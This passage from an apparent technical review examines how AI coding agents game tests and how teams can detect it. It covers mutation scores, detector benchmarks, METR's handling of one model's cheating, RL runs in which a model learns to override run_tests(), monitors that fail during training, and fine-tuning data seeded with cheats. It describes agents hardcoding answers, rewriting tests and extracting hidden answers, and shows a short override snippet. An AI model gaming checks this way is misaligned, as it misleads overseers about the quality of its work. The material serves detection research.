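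*Coverage*, the share of the code that the tests execute, would stay at 100% with the weakened tests, because every line still runs. A test can run a line and ignore a wrong result.

The difference between the two measures can therefore help locate weak tests, as *Mind the Gap* (2023) proposes. *MuMuTestUp* (2026) separates mutants on lines that no test runs from mutants that the tests run but do not detect, and treats the second group as evidence of weak assertions. Mutants in that group can also survive because the tests lack a useful input, as with the three survivors in the table.

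A mutation score can fall even if nobody weakened the tests, because a team may add code faster than tests. Comparing scores from different code can also mislead. In the lookup table for `minutes`, changing any of the three stored answers makes a visible test fail, but changing the default answer of 0 does not. With these four changes as the mutants, the tests score 75% on the gamed function, compared with 50% on the genuine one. To tell whether an agent weakened the tests, a team has to run the old and new tests on mutants of the same code.

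### How much coverage misses in practice

*SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that processes incoming mail. All the test's checks passed on a mutant that replaced the whole function with `return 0`, because GPT-5.4 had chosen a case with messages that the program had already seen, where the correct result was also 0. In a worked example from *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), a test runs all eleven changed lines of a patch but catches at most one of eight mutants if it checks only that the reported input no longer causes an error.

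*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.11 between line coverage and mutation score, partly because coverage was close to 100% almost everywhere and so varied little. Test suites with more tests tended to have lower mutation scores, so a growing suite isn't reassuring in itself. According to *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021), Inozemtseva and Holmes found a low to moderate correlation in 2014 when they compared suites with the same number of tests.

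Killing artificial mutants is useful only if test suites that kill more of them also find more real bugs. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) examined this for tests written by language models. When the models wrote tests for correct code, those with higher coverage also tended to find more real bugs. When the code already contained the bug, as it often does when an agent writes tests for its own code, coverage was nearly uninformative. In comparisons between models, mutation score had the strongest association with finding real bugs.

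Machine-written tests are not always worse than human ones. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's tests killed 75% of mutants, Cursor's 65%, the human tests 57% and Codex's 55%. The rate of vacuous tests was about 14% for Claude, Cursor and the humans, and 8% for Codex.

### Three detectors on short problems

EvilGenie compares several of these signs on the same runs. Gabor and colleagues used 154 hard puzzles from LiveCodeBench, nine of which had the defective tests described earlier. An agent had ten minutes to work on each puzzle in a folder containing the description, a solution file, the test cases and the script that runs them, all of which it could read and edit. The researchers withheld 30% of the test cases, up to ten per puzzle, without telling the agent.

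The study ran Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and applied three detectors. The first flagged any solution that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. The second flagged changes to the test files, and the third was a set of language models that read and judged each solution. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

The percentages for the 145 sound puzzles translate into these counts, out of 435 submissions:

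| | Explicit gaming | Heuristic solution | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by held-out tests | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Flagged by changes to test files | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Each of the four honest solutions that failed held-out tests failed only one test. Gemini made all five harmless file changes, deleting the test script after its solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues attribute this to training that teaches the model to clean up its own test files. They classify the deletions as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. In the remaining case, Gemini removed the time limit from the test script, but its solution was correct even by the original script.

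Reviewers confirmed five cases of explicit gaming on these puzzles, and the held-out tests detected two of them. Of the other three, one was a correct solution by Gemini that passed the held-out tests, and two were attempts by Claude to hardcode answers that failed even the visible tests. Three of the six heuristic solutions that passed the visible tests also passed every held-out test.

The judges did better. On the sound puzzles, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, and GPT-5's only error was one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges are highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests add very little. But this comparison covered only Codex and Claude, which together had only four confirmed cases of explicit gaming on sound puzzles. Catching all four is compatible with a true miss rate of about 50%. People also reviewed only flagged solutions and a few others,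 so the count would probably omit any case that every detector missed.

The judges made more mistakes on the defective puzzles, and Gabor and colleagues found many of those cases debatable. Across all puzzles, GPT-5 missed 2 of 12 confirmed cases and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other submissions. Gabor and colleagues report that a judge in METR's earlier study of GPT-5 also missed one case in six, but wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. In that study, 18 of 789 runs were gamed. At those rates, a judge would flag 15 gamed runs and about 35 honest ones, so only three in ten flags would be correct.

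The definition of reward hacking can change the measured rate even more than the choice of detector does. GPT-5 classified 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's submissions as reward hacking, but 25.3% if heuristic solutions counted too.

### Why held-out tests did so much better in SpecBench

In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues found gaps of tens of points with held-out tests, but in EvilGenie such tests seemed almost redundant. One reason is that EvilGenie's held-out tests are a random share of the original ones, so a heuristic that passes the visible tests will probably pass the hidden ones too. SpecBench's held-out tests combine features, so they expose faults that the visible tests can't.

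The failures also differed. EvilGenie's solutions are short, and explicit gaming leaves evidence in them, such as a list of answers or a command that reads the test file. SpecBench's failures more often came from large systems whose parts didn't fit together, and those systems contain no such evidence. A judge looking for cheating in the disconnected SQL database would correctly find none, even though the database fails 65% of its held-out tests.

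It is much harder for a judge to tell whether code is correct than whether it cheats. Agents reviewing finished work in BOBA-Bench were right only 53% of the time. A pipeline that builds large programs therefore needs held-out tests that combine features, even if its judge is good at spotting hardcoded answers.

### Comparing several runs at once

EvilGenie's judges read short programs. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian set a harder test in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. Their benchmark, TRACE (Testing Reward Anomalies in Code Environments), is unrelated to the method of the same name that cuts reasoning short. It contains 517 records of coding sessions, 268 with gaming and 249 without, and covers 54 kinds of exploit. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions with instructions to make the gaming subtle, and three software engineers reviewed them.

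A judge was given either single sessions or groups of five or ten, which let it compare suspicious behaviour with normal work. GPT-5.2 performed best, with a detection rate of 45% on single sessions and 63% in groups. Groups helped more when most of their sessions were honest, so the approach may work least well when an agent games nearly every task and the judge has little normal behaviour for comparison.

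The paper defines its detection rate as a macro F1 score, although its introduction presents GPT-5.2's 63% as the share of hacks detected. Macro F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for recognising gamed sessions and honest ones. With the benchmark's overall mix of sessions, a coin toss would score about 50%, and a judge that flagged nothing would score about 33%. A judge with no false alarms would reach 63% by catching only about a third of the gamed sessions. These figures are only a rough guide because the mix varied between groups. Claude Opus 4.5 was similarly cautious, as all its alarms were correct but it missed most of the gaming.

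The judges were good at naming exploits that involved changed tests or code aimed at particular test cases, but poor at naming those that involved leaked information or misused tools. They also often classed a session as honest if the user had accepted the result or the agent had openly described its shortcut. A pipeline can remove the first cue by hiding the user's replies from the judge.

The sessions are synthetic, and their author had instructions to make detection difficult, so judges may do better on ordinary runs. EvilGenie's results probably overstate how easily gaming can be detected in large codebases, because its tasks are contest puzzles, where Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be much easier.

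### One model, three time horizons

After a detector flags a run, someone still has to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent program. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

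METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The table shows them beside an invented pipeline with 100 runs, of which 50 passed without gaming, 20 passed by gaming and 30 failed.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Pass rate in the invented pipeline | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 50% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 62.5% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
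| Count as success | 70% | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. But this rule may underrate the model, because it assumes the model couldn't have solved any of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success makes the opposite assumption. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

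METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's software skills were not far beyond those of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

In a paired comparison of two versions of an agent, a team has to apply the same detector and the same scoring rule to both. If the invented pipeline's detector had missed half of the gamed runs, counting the other half as failures would give a pass rate of 60%. A detector that caught all of them would lower the rate to 50% without any change in the agent.

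## Change over time in training runs and working repositories

In most of the experiments so far, researchers judged finished work, which doesn't show when gaming began or how soon quality suffered. A training run can show both, because researchers can log the gate's result and the true result for every attempt. In working repositories, they have to reconstruct this from a project's history.

### A model learns to replace its tests

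Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, on medium and hard programming puzzles. The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the answer. It didn't mention that a function of the same name in the answer would replace the real one. If a puzzle asked for the `minutes` function, this answer would earn full reward:

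```python
class Solution:
    def minutes(self, text):
        return 0

def run_tests():
    pass
```

The gate was whichever `run_tests()` the training program called. Wong and colleagues ran the original tests separately as the reference measure. They classed an answer as reward hacking if it passed the tests the model had written but failed the original ones.

Before training, the model gamed or tried to game its tests in 0.09% of answers. In every run, it learned to replace the tests within about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps, and then went on to do so in nearly every answer, including correct ones. On new puzzles after training, 79% of its answers were reward hacks, and another 14% were correct but also replaced the tests. The new puzzles used different names for the test function, so the model hadn't just memorised one. A model trained in the same way without the loophole almost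 never gamed its tests.

The sign rule does poorly on these figures. The untrained model solved about 12% of the test puzzles. After training, between 14% and 21% of answers were correct, depending on how many of the 7% that left the tests alone were right. The pass rate had climbed to about 93% or more, so comparing the start with the end shows a large gap between the pass rate and the share of correct answers, but no fall in quality. In some runs, correct answers gave way to pure gaming near the end, and the rule could have caught that if a team had compared the middle of the run with its end.

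Other researchers have found the behaviour harder to produce. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models trained on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit were very slow to learn gaming unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily transfer gaming from one problem to another. Wong and colleagues' model didn't need to, because the same trick worked on every puzzle.

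### Penalties, screening and imperfect monitors

Wong and colleagues then added a monitor that checked each answer during training. The monitor was either the true labels, a probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity), or Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. In some runs, a flagged answer lost as much reward as a correct answer earned. In others, they excluded flagged answers from training, a method they call screening. They repeated each combination three times.

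| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Result with a penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | About 0% gaming | 0.9% gaming |
| Probe | About 80% | 0% gaming | Gaming took over in 1 of 3 runs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 50% | No run above 20% gaming | Gaming took over in 2 of 3 runs |

With the true labels, both methods also produced better coding than training without a loophole did. This surprised Wong and colleagues, who don't have an explanation.

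A more accurate monitor didn't reliably prevent more gaming. The probe stopped it completely at about 80% accuracy, but when Wong and colleagues flipped 10% of the true labels, gaming took over in one of the three penalty runs. The rewards explain how that can happen. A correct answer earned 3 points plus 0.5 for its format, and a wrong one usually earned just the 0.5. A gamed answer earned 3.5 points if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it. With nine in ten caught, its average reward was

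0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

which is still better than an honest wrong answer. Raising the penalty from 3 points to 4 would bring the average down to −0.1, but it would also punish honest answers more heavily whenever the monitor was wrong.

The Haiku judge caught 85% to 95% of gamed answers, but it was right only about half the time overall, so it must have flagged many honest ones. When used as a penalty, it still held gaming down, but the model learned less about coding. Across all the runs, higher monitor accuracy went with better coding (a correlation of 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening) but had no significant relationship with the rate of gaming. A team that logs only the gaming rate would therefore miss most of the damage a poor monitor does.

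Monitor accuracy also fell by about 16 points between the first and last ten steps of the runs in which gaming took over. In one run, the model's answers became unusually long, and the judge assessed long answers poorly. Wong and colleagues had too few runs to tell whether the model was learning to evade its monitor. Whatever the cause, a change in the judge's accuracy can distort a comparison between two periods.

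Another intervention, inoculation prompting, encourages the model to exploit loopholes during training and then removes that instruction for testing. Its results varied widely between runs, and the prompt that prevented the most gaming also harmed coding the most. Gaming also occurs outside code. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* and *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* both describe the same model learning to flatter users in medical conversations when flattery earned reward.

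### A few cheating examples in the training data

A model can also learn gaming before reinforcement learning starts. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. The gate checks whether the returned test passes. The reference measure is whether the model's expression solves the original puzzle, which a program can check exactly.

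Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning without fine-tuning them first. Only two learned to game the test, and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning with models they had first fine-tuned on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed its test, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer.

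After this fine-tuning, several previously resistant models began gaming within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended up gaming 96% of puzzles, so it solved at most 4%. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, the model gamed almost none and solved about 78%. This is strong evidence that the cheating examples caused the gaming, at least in this model. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to game, even with the cheating examples, and the gaming rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%.

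They built sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Higher shares generally led to earlier gaming in the three small models they tested. Llama 3.2 3B eventually reached a gaming rate of about 80% with all three shares. With the 5% set, the rates for the two Qwen models levelled off lower, at about 19% and 40%. This experiment didn't test shares below 5%, so the result for 1.2% depends on the larger models.

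The sign rule would have raised an alarm for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, where true success dropped as gaming took off. It would not have raised one for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where true success levelled off, unless noise pushed the measured value down.

The models also cheated in different ways. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test to accept any answer. Qwen2.5-3B, which did not receive the fine-tuning, calculated 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175. It used this method in all its gamed answers, so checking whether the test file had changed would not have caught any of them.

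Preventing gaming didn't always restore honest work. A strict instruction to leave the test alone reduced gaming in Qwen2.5-7B, but the model's true success fell to zero. Penalties for gaming let true success recover. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) instead starts from demonstrations, 10% of which were cheats. Its method, VARL, adds a reward from a second model that learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the trained model's answers. Gaming stayed minimal, and true success nearly matched that of a model trained on the true reward. The paper suggests that once gaming becomes common, the second model classifies it as machine output and stops rewarding it, but warns that this won't always work.

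Gaming learned on these puzzles carried over to ordinary programming. On the HumanEval benchmark, Khalifa and colleagues counted a solution as gamed if a model judge found copied test values or hardcoded answers in it. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that was gamed rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Two models with the same starting point

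Outside researchers rarely get to watch a large model's training, so they compare finished models. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models data-processing and programming tasks that they could solve honestly or by taking a shortcut. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and their initial training on text. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, and R1-Zero's on reinforcement learning. V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

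Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but not a clean test of reinforcement learning, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, those trained more heavily to reason through reinforcement learning also show more gaming, but these models differ in even more respects, including capability.

The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. Its sample sizes imply 275 observations per model, so 0.6% would be about two cases. But V3 has a rate above zero in each of the four groups of tasks, which would require at least four cases. The difference between the models, roughly 2 cases against 38, is still far too large to be chance.

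Thaman also measured correctness by recomputing the expected results on hidden data. R1-Zero scored 81.2% and V3 scored 77.8%. Gaming and correctness can rise together because a shortcut may lead to the right answer. In one task, o3 had to find certain records in a large log. It found a file meant for the grader that already listed them, and copied the list.

The reverse happened when Thaman closed off the shortcuts by hiding such files, protecting the grader and checking each step. Averaged over all 13 models, gaming fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, but correctness barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so tracking correctness alone would not have revealed the gaming or its decline.

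Training may also encourage agents to stop too early. Fu, who trains such agents, reports in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* that some guess which tests the evaluation will run, write a few easy ones, and declare the task finished once those pass. They don't tamper with anything. Fu has the impression that larger and more capable models do this more, but gives no counts.

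### Code that decays as an agent extends it

Quality can also decline without any training, as an agent keeps adding to one codebase. BOBA-Bench showed this with chains of requests in which broken behaviour stayed broken. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) also examined the structure of the code. It has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and extends its own earlier code, without its earlier conversation. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files and later requires support for five more languages, which is much easier to add if the agent planned for it.

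The experiment measures correctness with hidden tests and uses two measures of code structure. The agents never see the tests or their results, so they have no gate to fit their code to, and any decline is due to decay rather than gaming.

One measure, *structural erosion*, is based on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and grows with every `if` and loop. Each function gets a mass:

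mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 12, and ten functions of 9 lines with complexity 2. The large function has a mass of 12 × √100 = 120 and the small ones have a mass of 2 × √9 = 6 each, so erosion is 120/180, or 67%. Splitting the large function into four simple ones would reduce erosion to zero, and an agent that knew about the measure could do this mechanically.

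The other measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of checkpoint sequences and verbosity in 75.5%. In one sequence, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints because the agent kept adding nearly identical branches for new options. Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 human-written Python repositories, and erosion rose in 53% of them. Agent code averaged twice the erosion of the human repositories (0.68 against 0.34).

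Erosion reportedly grew five times as fast in agent code as in human code. This comparison treats one checkpoint as equivalent to one sampled commit (a single recorded change to a repository). A checkpoint requires a whole new feature, but a human commit may change only a few lines, so the larger steps could explain part of the difference.

The share of programs that passed all the core tests also fell, from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. These tests cover behaviour that the specification states or shows. Later requests may be harder, so decaying code may not explain all of the decline. The pass rate on the more exhaustive tests of functionality fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%, which would give little warning that the code's structure was getting worse.

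Orlanski and colleagues also tried telling agents to avoid wasteful and overcomplicated code. For GPT-5.5, this lowered average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases the code started out better but still deteriorated from checkpoint to checkpoint. A team that later removed the instruction would see the pass rate rise and the structure get worse. The sign rule would then raise an alarm, even though the agent had never seen a test.

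### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened to software projects after they adopted Cursor's code editor. The study covered 806 GitHub repositories containing Cursor configuration files and used the date of the first such file as the adoption date. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The study compared them with 1,380 repositories that had not adopted Cursor but had a similar history and the same main programming language, and followed both groups month by month until August 2025.

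Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a project has 100 code warnings before adopting Cursor and 150 afterwards, while similar projects without Cursor go from 100 to 115. The project would probably have reached about 115 warnings anyway, so the method attributes only the rise from 115 to 150, about 30%, to Cursor. This assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. He and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' trends in the months before adoption.

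The table gives their average estimates. The intervals follow from the standard errors they report.

| | Average change after adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added | +29% | +4% to +58% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Duplicated lines | +7% | −2% to +17% |
| Code complexity | +42% | +27% to +57% |

Projects added three to five times as many lines in their first month with Cursor, but that gain disappeared after two months. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted. A team that judged Cursor after one month would have seen most of the benefit but little sign that these problems would last. He and colleagues also found that projects with more warnings and complexity went on to add less code, so the early speed may have caused part of the later slowdown.

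Static-analysis warnings come from a program that searches code for likely faults without running it. Some are false alarms, and He and colleagues treat the count as an estimate of how much there is to review. Warnings and complexity are both totals for a whole project, so they grow with the amount of code. The estimates account for each project's size, so size alone shouldn't explain the increases if the model accurately captures how these totals grow with size.

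A team might adopt Cursor just as it starts a major new feature, and the feature alone could explain a burst of code followed by a return to normal. Developers can use Cursor without adding a configuration file, and a file doesn't show how much they used it. Both groups probably used other AI tools too, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time. Half of the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer, and agents have changed a great deal since then.

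The study also doesn't show whether code passed a gate. It counts commits and lines, which measure only how much code a project produced. He and colleagues cite a study by Watanabe and others that reports something like a pass rate. Projects in that study accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, but the study didn't follow the projects' quality afterwards. Neither study examined whether an agent had weakened a test or fitted its code to one, so neither measures gate gaming directly.

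## What the paired comparison misses and what it wrongly flags

Auditing more outputs reduces the sign rule's random errors, but even auditing every output would not remove its systematic ones. The rule wrongly flags a pipeline when something other than gaming raises the pass rate while quality falls, and it misses gaming that doesn't produce that pattern.

### The 1,000-task example without gaming

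In the example with 1,000 tasks a month, an update raised the pass rate from 60% to 75%, while the share of good code among passing outputs fell from 80% to 68%. Suppose both months cover the same tasks, and the agent does as well as before on the 600 it already passed. It now passes the gate on 150 harder tasks it used to fail, but makes honest mistakes on most of them.

| | Passing outputs | Good | False passes |
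|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that passed before the update | 600 | 480 | 120 |
| Harder tasks that now pass too | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| All passing outputs after the update | 750 | 510 | 240 |

The totals match the example, so the sign rule flags an agent that has only become more capable. The team still has a problem, because 120 faulty programs that the gate used to stop now get through. The team needs more thorough tests for hard tasks, and protecting the test files from tampering would not help.

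The table would look the same if the agent had hardcoded its answers on those 120 tasks, so someone has to read the newly passing code. In METR's study, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet also produced more passing patches, including more faulty ones.

### When the tasks, the gate or the judge changes

Suppose an agent fixes bugs and writes new features. The bug fixes have strict tests and the features have thin ones, so features pass more often, even though a smaller share of them are good. An update makes the agent better at both, and in the same month the team switches the agent from mostly fixes to mostly features.

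| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes attempted | 800 | 200 |
| Pass rate | 50% | 60% |
| Good among those that pass | 90% | 95% |
| Features attempted | 200 | 800 |
| Pass rate | 80% | 85% |
| Good among those that pass | 60% | 65% |
| **Pass rate, all tasks** | 56% | 80% |
| **Good among all that pass** | 81.4% | 69.5% |

Quality rises for both fixes and features but falls by 12 points overall, so the sign rule raises an alarm. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Applying the second month's rates to the first month's mix of 800 fixes and 200 features removes the reversal. The pass rate then rises from 56% to 65%, and quality rises from 81.4% to 87.2%.

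The mix of pull requests does shift in practice. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined 7,156 pull requests by five agents and found that projects merged 82.1% of those for documentation but only 66.1% of those for new features. Between the early and late parts of the period, the feature share of Claude Code's pull requests rose by 18.4 percentage points and the documentation share fell by 23.0. At the average merge rates, that shift alone would lower Claude Code's overall rate by three or four points, though the data include only 139 of its pull requests. Another agent, Devin, also had a larger share of features, up 9.8 points, yet its merge rate rose, so Pinna and colleagues conclude that its improvement may be larger than it looks.

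A loosened gate also produces a false alarm, because the extra outputs it lets through tend to be worse than those that already passed. In an extreme case, *Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports that lowering a grader's pass threshold to 10 out of 100 let 98% to 100% of patches through. A gate can also be too loose by accident. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose success check had a defect that favoured the agents. Of 4,320 runs, 1,244 had passed only because of the defect, and correcting the labels cut the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction ranged from 24.0 to 33.6 points depending on the agent, so subtracting the average correction from every score wouldn't have restored a fair comparison.

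Repairing a gate that rejects good code usually raises quality among passing outputs along with the pass rate, because the newly accepted outputs are good. The sign rule raises no alarm, but the team may credit the agent with an improvement that came from the repair. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had experts check a benchmark of scientific programming problems and found 192 defects that made correct solutions fail. On the corrected version, the share of subproblems solved rose by 29 to 40 percentage points across twelve models. Part of that gain came from clearer task descriptions rather than corrected grading.

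The cause of a gain is even harder to identify when the agent and the grading change at the same time. According to the leaderboard page for *CORE-Bench Hard*, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with a different agent program, especially after the benchmark's organisers corrected a few grading errors by hand.

Sometimes the gate doesn't run at all. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) reanalysed the published files of two leaderboards. On an airline customer-service benchmark, one agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger grading. The leaderboard had graded 51% of that agent's runs and stored the rest as failures. Grading the rest raised the agent's accuracy on the affected tasks from 30% to 43%. An update that changed only how the agent ended a conversation could have raised its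 pass rate. A code pipeline has the same weakness if it counts a crashed test run as a failed program.

If a model judges quality, switching to a stricter version of it can cause a false alarm. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had older and newer versions of Claude Opus and Gemini review the same scientific papers. The newer versions' acceptance rates were 52 and 53 percentage points lower, whereas running the same version again changed at most five decisions. A team whose pass rate was rising would have mistaken a change like that for a collapse in quality.

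A new version of a judge can be stricter or more lenient than the old one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions on student essays and found a significant shift in severity each time, but in no consistent direction. A new version can also lose the ability to tell outputs apart. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of a set of proposals the same score, and replacing version 3.1 with it changed 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30%. None of these three experiments involved judging code, so the shifts may differ in size there.

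The last false alarm comes from comparing a normal month with an unusually good one. Suppose true quality stays at 75% and a team audits 100 passing outputs a month. The best of twelve months will show about 82% on average, so a team that uses that month as its baseline should expect quality to appear to fall by about 7 points. More audits shrink the effect but don't remove it, since a month can also look good because its tasks happened to be easy. Similarly, maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged. All of these patches had passed an earlier review, so a second one could only lower the rate. METR attributes the difference to noise in reviewers' decisions.

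### Gaming that raises no alarm

The sign rule requires the pass rate to rise, but a pass rate near 100% has little room to do so. Most agents in SpecBench were already near 100% on the visible tests. The rule also misses an agent that has gamed its gate at a constant rate from the start, because it detects only changes. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, for example, comparing Claude Code under any two of the search programs would not have revealed the large gap present under both.

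Real progress can also hide gaming. In the earlier example, 480 of the 600 passing outputs were good. If an update turns 50 of the 120 false passes into good code, and the agent also games the gate on 60 tasks it used to fail, the pass rate rises from 60% to 66%. Quality rises from 80% to 80.3%, because 530 of the 660 passing outputs are now good. The sign rule therefore misses the 60 gamed passes, and even the share of false passes among all tasks grows only from 12% to 13%. Pass rate and quality also both rose in Cursor's tests of successive Claude Opus models.

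In other cases the reference measure misses the same faults as the gate. This is a particular risk when one model writes both the code and the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write solutions to short programming tasks and kept faulty ones that failed no more than half of the reference tests. The models then wrote their own tests. Tests written after the faulty code found about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Both rates would probably be higher on obvious faults, which the selection left out. The difference suggests that a model that has seen its own mistake tends to write tests that treat it as correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) adds that developers usually judge test-writing systems by whether the tests pass and cover the code,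 which rewards tests that encode a bug.

Finally, the harm may appear only after the comparison has been made. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) gave agents a second task that built on an earlier change to a project, written by either an agent or a person. Across four benchmarks and four models, agents tended to solve fewer of the second tasks when they built on agent code, though the effect varied with the model and the type of task. Standard measures of maintainability explained little of the difference. The clearest sign in the code was a subtle change in behaviour. A team could therefore audit a change on the day it was merged, check its complexity, and still miss the harm.

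*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) points out that researchers have studied such effects much less over longer periods. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) identified problems that 302,600 AI-written commits introduced into 6,299 repositories, then checked whether those problems were still present in the latest version. A team that used this method would have to wait several months to learn about this month's quality.

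### Reading the four combinations

Each combination of signs has several possible causes. In the table, quality means the share of good code among passing outputs.

| Pass rate | Quality | Causes that fit | Checks that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Gaming, success on harder tasks, a new mix of tasks, a loosened gate, a stricter judge, an unusually good baseline | Run both versions of the agent on the same tasks with the same gate and judge. If the pattern remains, read the new passes. |
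| Rises | Rises | Real improvement, repair of a gate that was too strict, a more lenient judge, progress that hides gaming, a shared blind spot | Re-grade the old outputs with the new gate and judge. Add impossible tasks and a different kind of test. |
| Falls | Falls | A worse agent, harder tasks, tests that have begun to reject good code | Run the old agent on the new tasks. Read a sample of the rejected outputs. |
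| Falls | Rises | Less gaming, a stricter gate, an agent that declines work it can't do, a more lenient judge | Re-grade the old outputs with the new gate. Read the outputs that no longer pass. |

The last row matters because a team that watches only the pass rate might reverse a good change, such as blocking a shortcut. When Cursor blocked access to the published answers, Opus 4.8's pass rate fell by 14 points, and a drop like that can look like damage to the agent.

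### Which remedy fits which fault

A fixed set of tasks removes the effect of a changed task mix. Running both versions of the agent on it takes roughly twice as much computation and requires keeping the old version available. The set also becomes less useful over time, because its tasks may enter training data and the team's real work changes. Replacing a few tasks each period and comparing results only on the tasks both periods share slows this decline.

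Freezing the gate prevents false alarms from repairs and loosened checks, provided the team also freezes the surrounding software. Hu and colleagues graded every saved solution with two versions of the numerical libraries it used, and accepted it if it passed with either. For each model, this changed 7 to 9 of 287 subproblems from fail to pass, all of which had failed only because of the library version.

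But a frozen gate keeps its defects, so the team will eventually have to repair it and re-grade the saved outputs with both versions. Liu recommends publishing the differences, because even a correct, announced repair to the banking tasks in the τ²-bench benchmark moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Re-grading can also go wrong. On the benchmark's telecom tasks, the re-grading command failed to recognise how four files had been recorded and rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools. The scores in those files fell by 59 to 82 points, but the command still finished normally. A team should read some of the outputs whose verdict changed before it trusts the new scores.

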